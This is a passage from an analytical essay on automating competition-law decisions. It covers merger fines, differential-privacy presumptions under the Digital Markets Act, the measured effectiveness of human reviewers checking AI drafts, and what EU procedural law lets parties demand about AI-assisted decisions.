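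Fines are the worst candidate of the four, although they involve the most arithmetic. Under its fining guidelines, the Commission multiplies a company's annual sales in the affected market by a percentage of up to 30 and by the number of years the infringement lasted. For cartels, it adds 15% to 25% of one year's sales. With €40 million in sales, five years and both rates at 20%, the result is 40 × 0.20 × 5 + 40 × 0.20 = €48 million. With both rates at 15%, it is €36 million. A program can calculate either sum, but officials have to choose the rates and weigh aggravating and mitigating circumstances before applying a cap of 10% of the company's worldwide turnover. They also have to decide whether to impose a fine at all, because the law allows one but does not require it.

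A fixed penalty for a late form would be easier to automate. Galetta and Hofmann write that speed and red-light cameras are the only systems in many countries that come close to full automation, and it is about as easy to establish that a form was late as that a driver ran a red light.

No competition authority is known to have let a machine make the final decision on a merger, an infringement or a fine. Singapore's Merger Decision Bot, despite its name, only answers officials' questions. Galetta and Hofmann found that public administrations very rarely automate entire procedures, and expected automation with human intervention at some point to remain the norm. In their examples from other regulators, automation also stops before the final decision. Italy's energy regulator, for instance, used AI tools to choose which companies to scrutinise.

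### The case for algorithmic antitrust

*Antitrust by Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) argues that competition authorities will have to rely increasingly on machine learning. Companies now set prices and deal with customers through software, which gives them subtler ways to avoid competing, and officials can't keep up using spreadsheets. The paper identifies a lack of technical capacity, legal pitfalls and public distrust as obstacles for authorities, but describes them all as manageable.

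Coglianese and Lai object to comparing algorithms with an ideal official, because real officials get tired, favour the first explanation they think of and treat similar cases differently. If a program makes fewer mistakes than they do, keeping the officials in charge harms the people affected by the extra mistakes. The right comparison is with real officials, and agencies that reject automation without measuring their own errors have not made it.

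The case for letting a machine decide alone is hard to make for mergers. An agency can compare a program's decisions with past ones, but that doesn't show whether the officials were right. To find out, somebody would have to study prices for years after each clearance. A prohibited merger never happens, so its effects can't be studied. Machine learning is most convincing where outcomes eventually become known in large numbers of cases, as with loans, which people either repay or don't.

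Companies like eBay and PayPal already resolve complaints through automated systems without directly involving their employees. These companies have vast numbers of small disputes to learn from, and each dispute usually affects only the buyer and the seller. By contrast, a merger authority sees a few hundred cases a year, and its mistakes can harm others, such as hospitals, that may not know the case exists.

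Consistency can also work against the people affected. A faulty program repeats the same mistake in every case until somebody corrects it, whereas a careless official makes mistakes only in their own cases. Robodebt reached hundreds of thousands of people this way. However, correcting the program once fixes all future cases, which training officials cannot do. An agency benefits from this only if it discovers the fault early, so it should start by automating decisions that people will contest quickly if they are wrong.

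Coglianese and Lai's arguments therefore support using machine learning for detection and analysis much more strongly than for final decisions, and detection was their main subject. Current models are far better at analysis than those of 2022. That weakens the objection that the technology isn't good enough, but evidence about which past mergers were harmful is still missing.

### Presumptions that a program can check

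A regulator can also rewrite a difficult question as one that a program can answer. *Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets* (Ribera Martínez, 2026) proposes this for the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest digital platforms combine personal data from their different services. A company would be presumed to comply if a technical measurement fell within a set range, so regulators would no longer have to follow every flow of data through the company, though the proposal doesn't let a machine decide cases.

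She worries that the ban suits older platforms better than AI models, which need large and varied data. She wants to permit learning across users, which improves a model for everybody, but limit learning from one user's history, which makes the service fit that person better and makes it harder to switch to a rival. Differential privacy adds random noise so that a model can learn general patterns while revealing little about any individual.

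The measurement is a number called epsilon (ε). In the standard definition, if two datasets are identical except that one includes a particular person, any given output may be at most e^ε times as likely with one as with the other, where e is about 2.718. A smaller ε means more privacy and usually a less useful model. Ribera Martínez suggests 2 < ε < 8, a range from US National Institute of Standards and Technology guidance, as the safe harbour, which regulators could adjust.

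| ε | Greatest permitted ratio (e^ε) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 2,981 |
| 10 | 22,026 |

The regulator would exercise its judgment once, in choosing the range, and a program could then apply that range to every company in the same way. This would satisfy a test of discretion far better than using a program to judge whether a particular use of data harmed competition.

The range is questionable at both ends. At the upper end, an output could be almost 3,000 times as likely with a person's data as without it, which is a weak guarantee, although it describes the worst case. A company with an ε of 1.5 would fall below the range even though it protects its users better. The lower limit is meant to keep the model useful, but a regulator has little reason to withhold the presumption from a company that accepts a less useful model. The regulator also has to count every use of the same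 data, because two uses with an ε of 5 each may give a combined guarantee as weak as an ε of 10.

A more basic objection is that ε measures privacy, while the Digital Markets Act is meant to keep markets open. Users may stay with an assistant because it holds years of their documents or because all their colleagues use it, and the company could meet the threshold without making it easier for them to leave. The presumption depends on a link between privacy and switching that Ribera Martínez argues for but does not measure. She acknowledges that some privacy techniques have no ε and would need substitute measures, and that the large platforms often control the privacy tools that are supposed to restrain them.

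A company that calculates its own ε could also make a mistake or leave out some of its uses of the data. A regulator would need access to the company's training systems, and engineers who understand them, before it could trust the number.

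## How well officials check a machine's work

Competition authorities keep final decisions with people, so when a program misjudges a merger, customers depend on an official to notice. In human review, an official checks a machine's output and has the power and information to change it. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI. But requiring an official to review the output doesn't ensure that they check it well, and a poor reviewer can add more errors than they correct.

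### Stopping, choosing and working together

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies human involvement by the questions a person is given while a machine works. A question is "real" only if different answers can lead to different results. In trivial monitoring, the person gets no real questions and can only let the machine finish or stop it. In an endpoint action, the person gets one real question at the end, and the answer is the result. In an involved interaction, the person gets several real questions and the machine keeps working in between, so each answer can change what it does next. The route planner in the table is the paper's example.

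| Form | A route planner | A program that drafts merger decisions | How it can become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Shows the driver one route to accept or reject | Drafts a clearance that the official can only approve or stop | The official has no time, or no apparent reason, to stop it |
| Endpoint action | Offers several routes | Sets out the case for clearance, for remedies and for a second phase, and the official chooses | The program makes one option look like the only serious one |
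| Involved interaction | Asks about departure times, stops and priorities as it plans | Asks the official to settle the market definition, then the likely new competitors, and drafts from the answers | The answers make no difference to the draft |

Supervision counts as trivial monitoring if the official can't change the draft, even if they approve every output. Levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale therefore fall into the same group, although only level 5 requires approval. Supervision goes beyond monitoring only if the official can rewrite the draft and knows the file well enough to do so.

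A fatal accident in March 2018 illustrates how monitoring fails. An Uber test car had been driving itself for 19 minutes with an employee at the wheel to take over if anything went wrong. As Chiodo and colleagues recount from the official investigation, the system detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react. The employee had been looking down for six seconds. She was inattentive, but the company had given her a job that few people could do well for long.

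An official who receives a draft clearance of the bed merger on the last afternoon of the 25 working days is in a similar position, because the merger would be cleared by default even if the official stopped the draft.

Even when officials can choose among outcomes, they may still find it harder to depart from a program's recommendation than to follow it. De Cooman (2024), in *Whose Bias Is It, Anyway?*, points out that an official who departs from the recommendation has to write reasons for doing so, while one who follows it can explain the decision more easily. The official may also fear being the one who overruled a system that is usually right. Chiodo and colleagues place the SCHUFA case here, because the bank's choice had shrunk to monitoring.

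They favour involved interaction, because each question whose answer affects the result reveals something about how the machine is working. It is also practical, since twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,048,576 possible outcomes, and nobody could pick from a list that long. But a program can ask many questions and ignore the answers. An agency can test for this by changing an answer and running the program again. If the draft on the bed merger stays the same whether or not the official treats intensive care beds as a separate market, the program ignored that answer.

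When a person and a machine work together, it is also harder to tell which of them caused an error. Chiodo and colleagues consider a trade-off unavoidable, since a longer exchange explains more about the result but makes the effect of each contribution harder to isolate. That seems too strong for software that always gives the same output for the same input, because an investigator could replay the exchange and change one answer at a time. It does fairly describe a language model that answers differently on each run. Their list of failures draws on consultations with start-ups and on earlier literature, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

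### How review can add errors

Suppose a machine errs in a share e of its cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of those errors, but also spoils a share w of the outputs that were right. The old errors that remain are e(1 − c), the new ones are (1 − e)w, and together they give the final error rate:

final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The table applies this to 1,000 drafts from a program that gets 10% of them wrong.

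| | Weak reviewer (c = 30%, w = 5%) | Good reviewer (c = 80%, w = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts before review | 100 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 30 | 80 |
| Errors left in place | 70 | 20 |
| Correct drafts spoiled | 45 | 18 |
| **Wrong drafts after review** | **115 (11.5%)** | **38 (3.8%)** |
| Drafts the reviewer changed | 75 | 98 |

The weak reviewer, who corrects 30% of bad drafts and spoils 5% of good ones, makes things worse. Good drafts outnumber bad ones by nine to one, so in 1,000 drafts this reviewer would correct about 30 and spoil about 45. At this error rate, review helps only if the share of bad drafts corrected (c) is more than nine times the share of good drafts spoiled (w).

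The more accurate the machine, the larger c must be relative to w for review to reduce errors. If the machine errs in 1% of cases, c has to be more than 99 times w. The good reviewer's c is only 40 times w, so the final error rate is 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.2%, more than twice the machine's own. This reviewer reduces errors only if the machine errs in more than about 2.4% of cases. The earlier calculation about officials who grow careless as errors become rare assumed that they never damage a correct draft. If they sometimes do, a careful official may add more errors than they remove when the model improves, even if they check exactly as before.

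Some errors are more serious than others, and a simple count ignores this. Suppose all the program's errors are clearances of harmful mergers, each doing 10 units of harm, and all the reviewer's new errors are needless second-phase investigations, each doing 1 unit. Without review, the 100 errors do 1,000 units of harm. With the weak reviewer, 70 of those errors remain and 45 new ones are added, so the harm falls to 70 × 10 + 45 = 745 units. An agency could reasonably keep that reviewer, though it should admit that the added caution raises the total number of errors from 100 to 115.

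### What the experiments found

Automation bias would lower c, since officials who accept outputs without enough checking correct few of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of this bias in medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted decisions. People may overlook signs of an error or believe the machine's judgment is better than their own. The strength of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

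The evidence for automation bias is weaker in public administration. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In one, they showed 605 participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher, telling some that an algorithm had made it and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and a repeat with 904 people gave the same result.

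The repeat study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, regardless of the prediction's source. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. When they tested 1,345 civil servants, they found no selective adherence and, again, no automation bias. They suspected that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination.

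These results are less reassuring than they seem. The experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, so people who defer too much to both would show no automation bias. An agency cares about how much its officials wrongly defer overall. The participants also had the contradictory evidence in front of them, whereas in the bed merger the evidence against a draft may be in one of 38,000 emails that the program ranked too low for anyone to read.

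Dutch police officers behaved similarly in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), a two-by-two experiment with a realistic mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. This casts doubt on whether the explanations that come with BRAVA's scores make officials more discerning, although a tender is a different kind of problem from a police patrol.

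This stubbornness affects both c and w, because officials who trust their intuition over the program correct its errors when they are right and spoil its correct outputs when they are wrong. *'Just like I thought'* concludes that officers' discretion can correct faulty advice, and that a fair system may fail to correct an officer's bias.

The findings on deference and stubbornness may both be right if officials defer to a machine mainly when they have no opinion of their own. Police officers already have opinions about where crime happens when they see a program's predictions, whereas an official who opens a summary of 40,000 documents usually has no opinion of what is in them. Officials would then probably trust a machine too much when it ranks and summarises evidence, and more selectively in the final assessment, where they have a theory of the case to protect. This is a guess, but an agency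 could test it by measuring c and w separately for each task.

### Lawyers who check language models

In research on language models, lawyers have the most trouble with text that is plausible but wrong. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports interviews with US public defenders, who found misleading summaries harder to catch than false citations. One described asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the state's courts were split and cite a real case that did not support that claim. The defender knew this from reading the cases, the step a busy lawyer is most tempted to skip.

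In a Polish experiment, language models took the exam for members of the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public procurement. The experts who graded the written judgments found "cardinal errors" in them. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) quotes one expert's comment on an answer of over 3,500 words: "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The committee worried that such fluent writing would fool inexperienced lawyers. Current models write much better judgments than those of 2025, but they are also more convincing when they are wrong. The experts were also better placed to catch errors than an official would be, because an examiner's whole task is to look for mistakes, while an official with a draft clearance wants to finish the case.

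Experience with errors may make people check more. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times reported an average of 4.2 out of 5 for checking, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. The encounters may not have caused the checking, because students who check more will also discover more fabrications. The survey also relied on students' own reports and didn't test whether their checking found errors.

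Even professionals can fail to catch a machine's errors. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* mentions AI fabrications in court filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026, although these firms had good reason to check and the staff to do it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of people judging the answers of an AI system that they know is right most of the time, and concludes that giving them meaningful assistance is not easy.

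All of these tasks differ from a competition case in important ways. A participant usually spends minutes on a question whose answer the researchers know, and has nothing to lose. An official spends weeks on a file, may never find out whether a clearance was right, and has colleagues and a reputation to consider. Experiments also tend to include many machine errors, because researchers need them to get results, and people who often see errors will look for them. If an agency's program makes an error in only one draft in 100, officials may check less carefully than the participants did.

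In a competition case, unlike in an experiment, the companies' lawyers also look for errors. If the Commission objects to a merger, they will go through its reasoning for weeks, but they have no reason to point out an error that favours their clients.

### A second official

De Cooman proposes a four-eyes principle for competition proceedings, under which a second person must approve both an official's decision and the statement of reasons for it. A team that hasn't used the screening program would check whether the investigators relied on it too much. The idea comes from a common complaint about competition authorities, that officials who have spent years building a case are badly placed to judge it. De Cooman argues that if separating investigators from decision-makers helps with that problem, it should also help with deference to a machine.

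France and Belgium already separate investigation from decision. In France, an independent investigation service opens the case, gathers the evidence and writes a report, and a board decides after hearing the companies. Belgium has divided the work in a similar way since 2013. Its deciding body has described its task as checking the "material accuracy, consistency, completeness and reliability" of the investigator's data, and the same checks would suit a review of a program's output well.

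The European Commission has no such division, and De Cooman doesn't expect it to create one. He would instead extend the role of its hearing officer, an official outside the investigating team who protects the parties' procedural rights. The Commission created the post in 1982, when the director in charge of a case generally presided over its oral hearing. It later gave the hearing officer power over deadlines and disputes about access to the file. Since 2011 the role has also covered procedural rights during investigations, including dawn raids. A hearing officer could therefore ask what a screening program found and what officials did to verify it before those officials visit a company.

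In the French and Belgian models, as De Cooman describes them, the deciding body takes over after the investigation, too late to stop a raid based on a bad flag. It could approve raids beforehand, but then it would have a stake in a case it must later judge. A hearing officer would avoid that problem because they don't decide the case. But the post would need someone who understands false-positive rates, and most of its work so far has called for a lawyer.

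De Cooman argues for the four-eyes principle from institutional design but doesn't test it. An experiment he cites counts against its simplest version. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flight tasks. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to report and to follow a wrong instruction that other instruments contradicted. But the crew members sat together and saw the same screens, while De Cooman's second official would belong to a different team and have a different job. The result therefore applies more to two colleagues who sign the same draft than to a hearing officer.

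By the error formula, if a second weak reviewer checks all 1,000 drafts after the first, at the same rates, the final error rises from 11.5% to 0.115 × 0.7 + 0.885 × 0.05 = 12.5%. A second good reviewer lowers it from 3.8% to 2.7%, but doubles the work. It may be better to use the second official selectively. Suppose this person checks only the 75 drafts the weak reviewer changed and judges 80% of them correctly. Nine of the 45 spoiled drafts would stay spoiled, and six of the 30 corrections would be lost. With the 70 errors the first reviewer missed, that leaves 85 wrong drafts, compared with the machine's original 100.

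### First views, planted errors and override rates

An official can also record a decision before seeing the machine's answer. De Cooman describes anchoring, the tendency to stick close to the first information one receives, and deciding first would stop the machine's answer from becoming the anchor. The value of this step depends on whether people and machines make different mistakes. Suppose an official and a program each misjudge 100 of 1,000 simple mergers, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be wrong in 10 cases and disagree in 180. If a closer look settles 80% of the disagreements correctly, the 10 shared errors and 36 others remain, for a total of 46. If they are both wrong in 50 cases, perhaps because the program learned from decisions by the same officials, they disagree in only 100. The 50 shared errors and 20 others then remain, for a total of 70.

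The police experiment suggests that officials who write down "clear" before seeing the program's answer may defend their view, accepting the program's answer when it matches and dismissing it when it doesn't. An agency could reduce this by sending disagreements to someone else. The larger drawback is that the official has to do the whole case first, so the program saves no time. As a compromise, the agency could ask for a first view on one decisive point, such as whether intensive care beds form a separate market, and for a full first view in a random sample of cases.

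An agency can measure c, the share of errors that reviewers catch, directly by planting known mistakes in some drafts and counting how many they find. If they find 30 out of 50, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. The agency must also count how many correct drafts the reviewers change, or it will reward officials who object to everything. John and colleagues' survey offers some indirect evidence that encountering errors may keep people alert. In a live merger, a planted error might slip into the decision or the official file, so it would be safer to use copies of closed cases, although officials would then know they were being tested.

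Limits on time and workload are based more on common sense than on measurement. Green, who studied policies on human oversight of government algorithms (Green 2021), later told the *Financial Times* that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review (Ford School 2025). If a proper check of a merger draft takes three hours, a head of unit who receives forty drafts a week would need 120 hours. An agency can time its own checks to set a workload limit, and it can require drafts to arrive well before the legal deadline. A minimum reading time is a weaker rule, because a document can be open on a screen without the official reading it.

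Many agencies could easily report how often officials override a program, since the drafting log already contains the changes, but this rate doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. In the table above, the weak reviewer changed 7.5% of drafts and the good one 9.8%, but only 40% of the weak reviewer's changes were improvements, compared with 82% of the good reviewer's. The agency therefore has to grade a sample of the changes and a sample of the unchanged drafts. If it sets a target for overrides, officials will meet it by making trivial edits.

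In Skitka and colleagues' experiment with crews, training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed something the automation had failed to report. In the bed merger, such training might help an official reject a precedent that the draft misuses, but it would do little to help the official find the email that the ranking missed. Under the EU's AI Act, overseers of high-risk systems are expected to remain aware of automation bias, but De Cooman agrees with critics who consider awareness an insufficient safeguard.

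There is somewhat better evidence that accountability helps. In another experiment from 2000 that De Cooman cites, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Officials who must confirm that they opened every source are accountable in this way, as long as someone occasionally asks them about one of those sources.

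Software can also direct the official's attention. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) assumes that summaries will contain errors and tries to alert the reader to omissions and unsupported claims. A similar tool could compare a summary of the hospitals' replies with the originals and list the three objections that the summary left out. This addresses the omissions that training did not reduce. However, the official would then rely on the tool as well, so the agency would have to measure how often it misses something.

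### Control or reassurance

Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, objects to relying on people to oversee automated decisions. Decades of research have found that people monitor automated systems poorly because they get bored, tire of alarms or trust the machine too much. Yet EU policy documents on AI present human control as a solution. Koulu traces this to a 1951 list by the psychologist Paul Fitts of what people do better than machines, such as judgment and improvisation, and what machines do better, such as fast calculation. The list made sense for the air traffic control of its time. Koulu suggests that human oversight survives in policy partly because it makes automated decisions look legitimate, whether or not anybody controls them.

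Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that when designers automate the easy parts of a job, the difficult parts left to people become harder. In a merger office, the easy parts are the simple clearances on which new officials learn. If a program drafts all of those, an official may first analyse a market unaided in a case that the program couldn't handle.

A reviewer who misses a machine's errors may also be blamed for them. Madeleine Clare Elish, whom Koulu discusses, calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After the Uber self-driving car accident, liability fell on the employee at the wheel, not the company. An agency could similarly blame a case handler for approving one bad draft out of forty, even though the underlying mistake was giving one person that many drafts to check.

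Green reviewed 41 policies that expect people to oversee algorithms and reached a related conclusion. The evidence suggested that people can't perform the oversight the policies expect, and that they sometimes override algorithms in harmful ways. The policies therefore give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty systems. The review predates current language models, so it doesn't show how well people supervise them. But its argument is more about human reviewers than about the systems they check, and the newer studies of lawyers don't suggest that fluent text is easier to check than a risk score.

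Defenders of automation such as Coglianese and Lai reply that officials also make mistakes when they work without machines. De Cooman, who is not an enthusiast for automation, agrees, and points to officials' incentives as well as their mental shortcuts. Officials may want a case to end in an infringement decision because, as he quotes the lawyer Ian Forrester saying, "promotions flow from taking decisions, and not from not taking decisions".

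Judges who check a machine's work may themselves be swayed by legally irrelevant facts. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared, which was legally irrelevant, and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges but not the model, which applied precedent correctly. Law students in the same experiment also disregarded sympathy. The result is suggestive at most, because it rests on 31 judges and a single case. If it holds more widely, a judge reviewing the model's answer might replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

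If a program and its reviewer together make fewer mistakes than officials working alone, that supports using the program, but it doesn't show that the review helps. Suppose that officials working alone misjudge 15% of simple mergers, the program alone misjudges 10%, and the program with a weak reviewer misjudges 11.5%. The agency could truthfully announce that its new system, with a human in the loop, makes fewer mistakes than its old one, even though the reviewer was adding mistakes. Accuracy would not be a reason to keep the official, but there may be other good reasons, such as the need for somebody to explain the decision to a court.

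Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its use, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval through a democratic review. For merger drafts, the evidence would come from grading the same cases before and after review, and from grading decisions that officials made without the program. This would take many cases. Among 1,000 drafts, the weak reviewer spoils 45 and corrects 30, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the review did no harm.

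## What parties can demand and courts can review

If officials miss a program's error, the company's lawyers may still find it. Their chances depend partly on what the agency must disclose to them.

Suppose the European Commission prohibits the bed merger after using AI for three tasks. A program ranked the 40,000 internal documents, and an email in which a manager worried about the start-up Heron came near the top. A machine-learning model forecast that the merger would raise the price of intensive care beds by 6%. A language model then drafted much of the decision, and officials corrected the draft before the Commission adopted it. The bed makers have about two months to sue in the General Court.

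EU law has long given parties the right to see the Commission's file, to be heard before the decision and to receive a statement of reasons with it. No EU court is known to have applied these rights to a merger decision that relied on machine learning, so lawyers have to argue from cases on other subjects.

### The statement of reasons

The EU treaties require the Commission to give reasons for its decisions. Under a 2020 judgment, which Hofmann and Lorenzoni quote, the reasons must allow the person concerned to defend their rights and decide whether to go to court, and allow the court to review the decision. In that case, the Netherlands had refused visas to two people because other EU states objected. The Court of Justice held that the Dutch authorities had to name the objecting state and give the specific ground for refusal. By the same logic, the Commission presumably could not prohibit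 the bed merger just because a model had forecast a 6% price rise. It would have to explain what data and assumptions led to that figure and why it mattered.

The Commission must also give its reasons with the decision. EU courts do not normally let an institution supply missing reasons after a company has sued, so the Commission could not wait for a lawsuit and then run software to explain the forecast. If a language model wrote the first draft, the reasoning still legally becomes the Commission's own once it adopts the text, just as it would if a junior official had written the draft.

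Hofmann and Lorenzoni point out that "explainability" can mean explaining how a system works in general or what led to a particular decision. The bed makers mainly need an explanation of the decision, because a description of how a language model learns from internet text would not explain why the Commission considered Heron a serious rival.

Galetta and Hofmann argue that a decision should disclose that the agency used an automated tool, which data the tool processed and how its output influenced the result. The case law does not currently clearly require all of this. French law already gives people a right to know when an authority has based a decision on algorithmic processing, and to ask about the criteria and their weights. Galetta and Hofmann find the early experience with this law unpromising, because understanding a system may not help people understand their own case.

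A short factual disclosure could be more useful than a technical one. If the decision stated that a program had ranked the documents and that officials had read the first 5,000, the bed makers' lawyers would know to search the other 35,000.

### Explanations that software produces afterwards

Some tools produce their own explanations. One of the two techniques in Spain's BRAVA is SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide a score among the inputs. Suppose a screening program scores tenders on two features, and Tender B has both. The first is a large relative distance, meaning that the winner's lead is large compared with the spacing of the losing bids. The second is a small spread among all the bids.

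| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| Large relative distance only | 0.25 |
| Small spread only | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.95 |

SHAP adds the features in every possible order and averages what each contributes. The relative distance raises the score by 0.20 if it comes first and by 0.80 if it comes second, so its share is 0.50. The spread's share is (0.10 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.40. Adding both shares to the starting score of 0.05 gives 0.95.

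The starting score depends on the tenders that the developers use for comparison. If they compare tender B only with tenders for medical equipment, and all of those have a large relative distance, the starting score is 0.25. The spread then accounts for all of the remaining 0.70, and the relative distance accounts for none of it. An official would see a different explanation for the same tender, although the program and the score have not changed.

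Both explanations are arithmetically correct, but neither is a reason to believe that the firms colluded. The authority would still have to show why the pattern points to a cartel rather than, say, a shared supplier.

The problem is worse with a language model. If an official asks why it recommended prohibition, it generates new text that fits the recommendation. That text may be just as fluent when the real cause was the order of the passages in the model's input. Galetta and Hofmann warn that software that reconstructs reasons from an output may present considerations it has learned to treat as legitimate instead of those that produced the result.

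Officials can also decide on instinct and find reasons later, and courts mainly review the written reasons. If the email about Heron, the hospitals' replies and the market shares are enough to justify the prohibition, courts should uphold it even if nobody knows why a model first suggested it. Where the reasons came from matters more when the model's output is itself evidence, like the 6% forecast, or when the agency has discretion. EU courts can annul a decision if an authority used its powers for an improper purpose, but a company will struggle to prove this if software wrote the official reasons after the decision.

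An explanation is more useful if the company can test it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a person in Austria who had been refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22). It held that handing over a complex formula was not enough, and that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. The bed makers can't rely on this ruling, because it applies data protection law, but they could ask a similar question, such as whether the forecast would still be 6% if Heron entered the market within two years. The Commission could answer by running the model again.

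### The right to be heard

The Commission may base a prohibition only on objections that the companies had a chance to answer. The closest precedent for an AI forecast involves an econometric model of a merger's effect on prices. The Commission relied partly on this model in January 2013, when it prohibited UPS, the American parcel company, from taking over a Dutch rival, TNT Express. Officials had discussed earlier versions with UPS but never showed it the final one, which was ready more than two months before the decision. The General Court annulled the prohibition in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2019. UPS had to show only that it might have been better able to defend itself, not that the Commission would have decided differently.

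The Court of Justice required disclosure of both the model and the methodological choices behind it. This rule is settled for econometric models, and it would be odd to exempt a forecast because its model is harder to understand. For machine learning, the methodological choices would include the training data, the settings and the model version. An agency that rents its model could break the rule by accident if the vendor updated the model after the statement of objections, because the final forecast might then come from a version the bed makers had never seen.

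An agency also can't use a heavy caseload as a reason to skip hearings. Galetta and Hofmann discuss a case decided in 2014 in which the Dutch government argued that hearing people before demanding customs payments would be inefficient because there were so many demands. The Court of Justice upheld the right to a hearing, but added that a breach leads to annulment only if the outcome could have been different without the breach.

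Automation could give an agency more time to hear the parties by producing a draft decision quickly. But Galetta and Hofmann note that it is difficult to link what someone says in a hearing to the data in a system. If the bed makers report that Heron went bankrupt last month, an official has to update both the forecast and the draft, or the decision may still describe Heron as a promising competitor.

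### What belongs to the file

After the statement of objections, the bed makers may see the documents the Commission obtained during its investigation, including those it doesn't rely on, but not other companies' business secrets or the Commission's internal documents. If a program ranked some hospitals' replies or rivals' papers at the bottom, the bed makers' lawyers can search them with their own software. This protects the bed makers against a poor ranking better than a description of the ranking program would.

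It is less clear whether parties may see the program's own output. Hofmann and Lorenzoni consider it an open question whether access covers the raw results of an AI search. Galetta and Hofmann see an argument that software is part of the file, because code can serve the same function as administrative rules. They also think access should cover the sources and specific data that a system processed. The Commission's notice on access to the file excludes internal drafts but gives parties access to the results of commissioned studies, along with their terms of reference and methodology. The 6% forecast resembles such a study, but a language model's draft would still count as an internal draft.

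| What the bed makers ask for | Likely answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the program found and the Commission relies on | Yes, without others' business secrets | Settled |
| The final forecasting model, with its settings | Yes | Settled for econometric models; argument for machine learning |
| Error rates of the forecasting model | Probably, since they affect how reliable the evidence is | Argument |
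| Scores and ranking of the documents | Uncertain | Argument |
| Prompts for searching and drafting | Probably not, unless the output serves as evidence | Argument |
| The language model's drafts | Probably not | Settled for internal drafts; no known ruling on AI drafts |
| Source code | Uncertain, and often of little use | Argument in EU competition law |

In exceptional circumstances, EU judges can order the Commission to disclose internal documents, but a company that wants them needs serious evidence that something went wrong. Such evidence may be hard to find without the documents.

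In 2017 a regional administrative court in Rome went further on source code, ordering Italy's education ministry to give a teachers' union the code of a program that had assigned teachers to schools. The court treated the code as an administrative document. That approach makes sense for rule-based software, where the code contains the rules. But Hofmann and Lorenzoni doubt that the code of a machine-learning search tool would help non-experts, and note that disclosing it could harm future investigations.

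A right to see prompts or search results helps a party only if the agency kept them. In 2022 the General Court annulled a €997 million fine on the chip maker Qualcomm, partly because the Commission had not properly recorded meetings and calls with other companies that might have helped Qualcomm's defence. A lawyer could argue that the duty to keep records also covers an AI system's searches, but no court is known to have ruled on this.

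### What judges can check

The General Court reviews the merger decision and does not decide the merger again. The judges check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it supports the conclusion. This test comes from *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), in which the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of a decision prohibiting a packaging company's takeover of a maker of machines for plastic bottles.

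Judges could apply this test to the 6% forecast without understanding the model's internal weights. They could check the sales figures against the file. If the model predicts 6% on one run and 2% on the next, they have reason to doubt its reliability. If the model's data end before Heron announced its first bed, the evidence may be incomplete. If the forecast assumes that no competitor would react to higher prices, it may not support a prohibition even if the calculation is correct.

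The requirement to consider all the relevant evidence could push agencies to use AI. Hofmann and Lorenzoni suggest that in markets that produce a lot of data, analysis by people alone might not count as a full and impartial assessment. A company could argue, for example, that officials who read only 2,000 of 40,000 documents should have searched the rest with a program. No court is known to have annulled a competition decision for that reason.

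A 2022 judgment came closer to restricting machine learning. It concerned Belgium's version of an EU directive under which authorities screen air passengers' data using predetermined criteria. The Court of Justice held that the requirement for predetermined criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human review. Galetta and Hofmann say this is arguably a side remark, and they read it as excluding only technology whose decisions people cannot review. The Merger Regulation doesn't require predetermined criteria for the Commission's software, so the bed makers could use the judgment only by analogy.

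They might do better with a more general rule that Galetta and Hofmann draw from a case about automatic copyright filters. When software limits fundamental rights, legislation must set clear and precise rules for its use, especially when the process is automated. Companies have some of these rights too, but it is uncertain how specific the rules must be for a tool that only helps an official.

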